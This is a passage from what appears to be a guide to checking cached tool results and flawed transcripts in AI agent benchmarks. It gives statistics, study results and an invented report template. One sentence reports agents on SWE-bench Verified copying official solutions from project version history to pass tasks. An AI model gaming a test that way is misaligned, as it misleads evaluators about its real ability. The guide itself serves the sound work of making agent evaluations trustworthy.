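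2. **Log every miss and what the harness did about it.** A miss may have led to an error, a live call, a similar stored result or an invented one. Counting them separately for each model shows whether the recording favours the agents that made it.
3. **Read the affected data after every write, once through the cache and once around it.** A difference between the two readings means that the cache ignored the agent's own action. The harness should do this out of the agent's sight, so that the extra reading doesn't alter its behaviour.
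4. **Compare the dates in different sources.** The system clock, the newest file and the latest news story should be consistent with one another. This catches a world assembled from several different days, in which each result was correct when the harness stored it.

If p is the true share of wrong hits, a random sample of n hits contains no mismatch with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 300, this probability is 5% when p is about 1%, so 300 hits without a mismatch rule out an error rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. A 1% error rate may be too high for long tasks, because a task with 20 hits would have an 18% chance of including at least one wrong result. Reducing that chance to 1% requires an error rate of about 0.05%, which would take about 6,000 hits without a mismatch to confirm. The sample should also come from many tasks, because 300 hits on one stored page test only that page.

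### Can a model check the transcripts instead?

A language model can read far more transcripts than people can. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (July 2026), Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues tested how well models find flaws in them. They gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 written instructions for detecting four kinds of flaw. People then graded 742 of the transcripts from 0 to 3, with 2 or more counting as a clear flaw. The study deliberately oversampled transcripts that the models had flagged, and the percentages below adjust for this.

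| Flaw | Flawed transcripts caught, GPT-5.4 | Flawed transcripts caught, Sonnet 4.6 | Sound transcripts passed, GPT-5.4 | Sound transcripts passed, Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could see the answer | 70% | 42% | 84% | 95% |
| The answer's format was unclear | 25% | 45% | 97% | 89% |
| The answer was easy to guess | 93% | 44% | 86% | 94% |
| A tool failed | 74% | 17% | 89% | 92% |

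Tool failure is the category closest to a faulty cache, and it had the worst results overall. GPT-5.4 caught 74% of the cases, but the published scores imply that only about one in six of its flags was right. Commands often fail in ordinary work, and the model had no information about which failures the benchmark's designers intended. CORE-Bench, for example, deliberately leaves out software packages that the agent has to install. Few tool failures were confirmed, so the true rate could be anywhere from 42% to 100%. The graders could see the models' verdicts, which may have inflated the measured agreement.

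The method still found real problems. For example, it found agents working on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, that had copied the official solution from a project's version history. This makes it useful for choosing which transcripts people should read first.

A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence. Mohl and colleagues calculate that finding no flaws in about 75 transcripts rules out a flaw rate above 5% if people grade them and catch 80% of flaws. A model that catches half of flaws would need to grade about 120. By the same calculation, Sonnet 4.6, which catches 17% of tool failures, would need about 350.

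A reader of the transcript, like the agent, can recognise a stale cached result only if something else in the transcript contradicts it, so transcript analysis can't replace the live check.

### A reporting template

Readers can repeat these checks only if they know where each tool result came from. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends logging the grader's inputs, instructions and decision. The log should also record whether each tool result was live, stored or simulated, and when the harness last fetched it from the live source. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends sharing transcripts or configuration details. It cites SWE-bench, whose public logs let outsiders work out how much agents had gained from the version history.

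The following report describes an invented comparison of two models, A and B, in a copy of the lamp shop. A's lead with stored pages is probably real, but the live sample is too small to show whether A also leads on live pages.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Which model completes more purchasing tasks with the same information. Not a forecast of live success |
| Setting | Working copy of the shop. Suppliers' web pages come from a cache filled on 3 November 2026, and the clock shows that date |
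| Runs | 100 tasks, five runs per model, in random order |
| Model responses | All new. The provider's prompt caching was on |
| Cache key | Tool, arguments and earlier calls that change the shop. Commands never cached |
| Misses | A: 480 of 9,600 lookups (5%). B: 920 of 9,200 (10%). The harness fetched these pages live on 4–6 November |
| Live check | 300 random hits, 3 mismatches: 1.0% (95% interval 0.2–2.9%) |
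| Readings after writes | 1,140 orders, all visible at the next reading |
| Dates | In 14 runs, the agent saw two prices for one product, from different days |
| State between runs | New container for every run, identifiers logged, no operations pending at scoring |
| Grader | An agent that did nothing passed 0 of 100 tasks. The reference solutions passed all 100 |
| Scores | A: 62% (±7.8 points). B: 55% (±8.0 points). Clustered by task |
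| Difference | A leads by 7 points (95% interval 0.8 to 13.2), paired by task |
| Live sample | 40 tasks, one run per model with live supplier pages: A leads by 5 points (−12 to 22) |
| Records | All transcripts, with the source and fetch time of every tool result |
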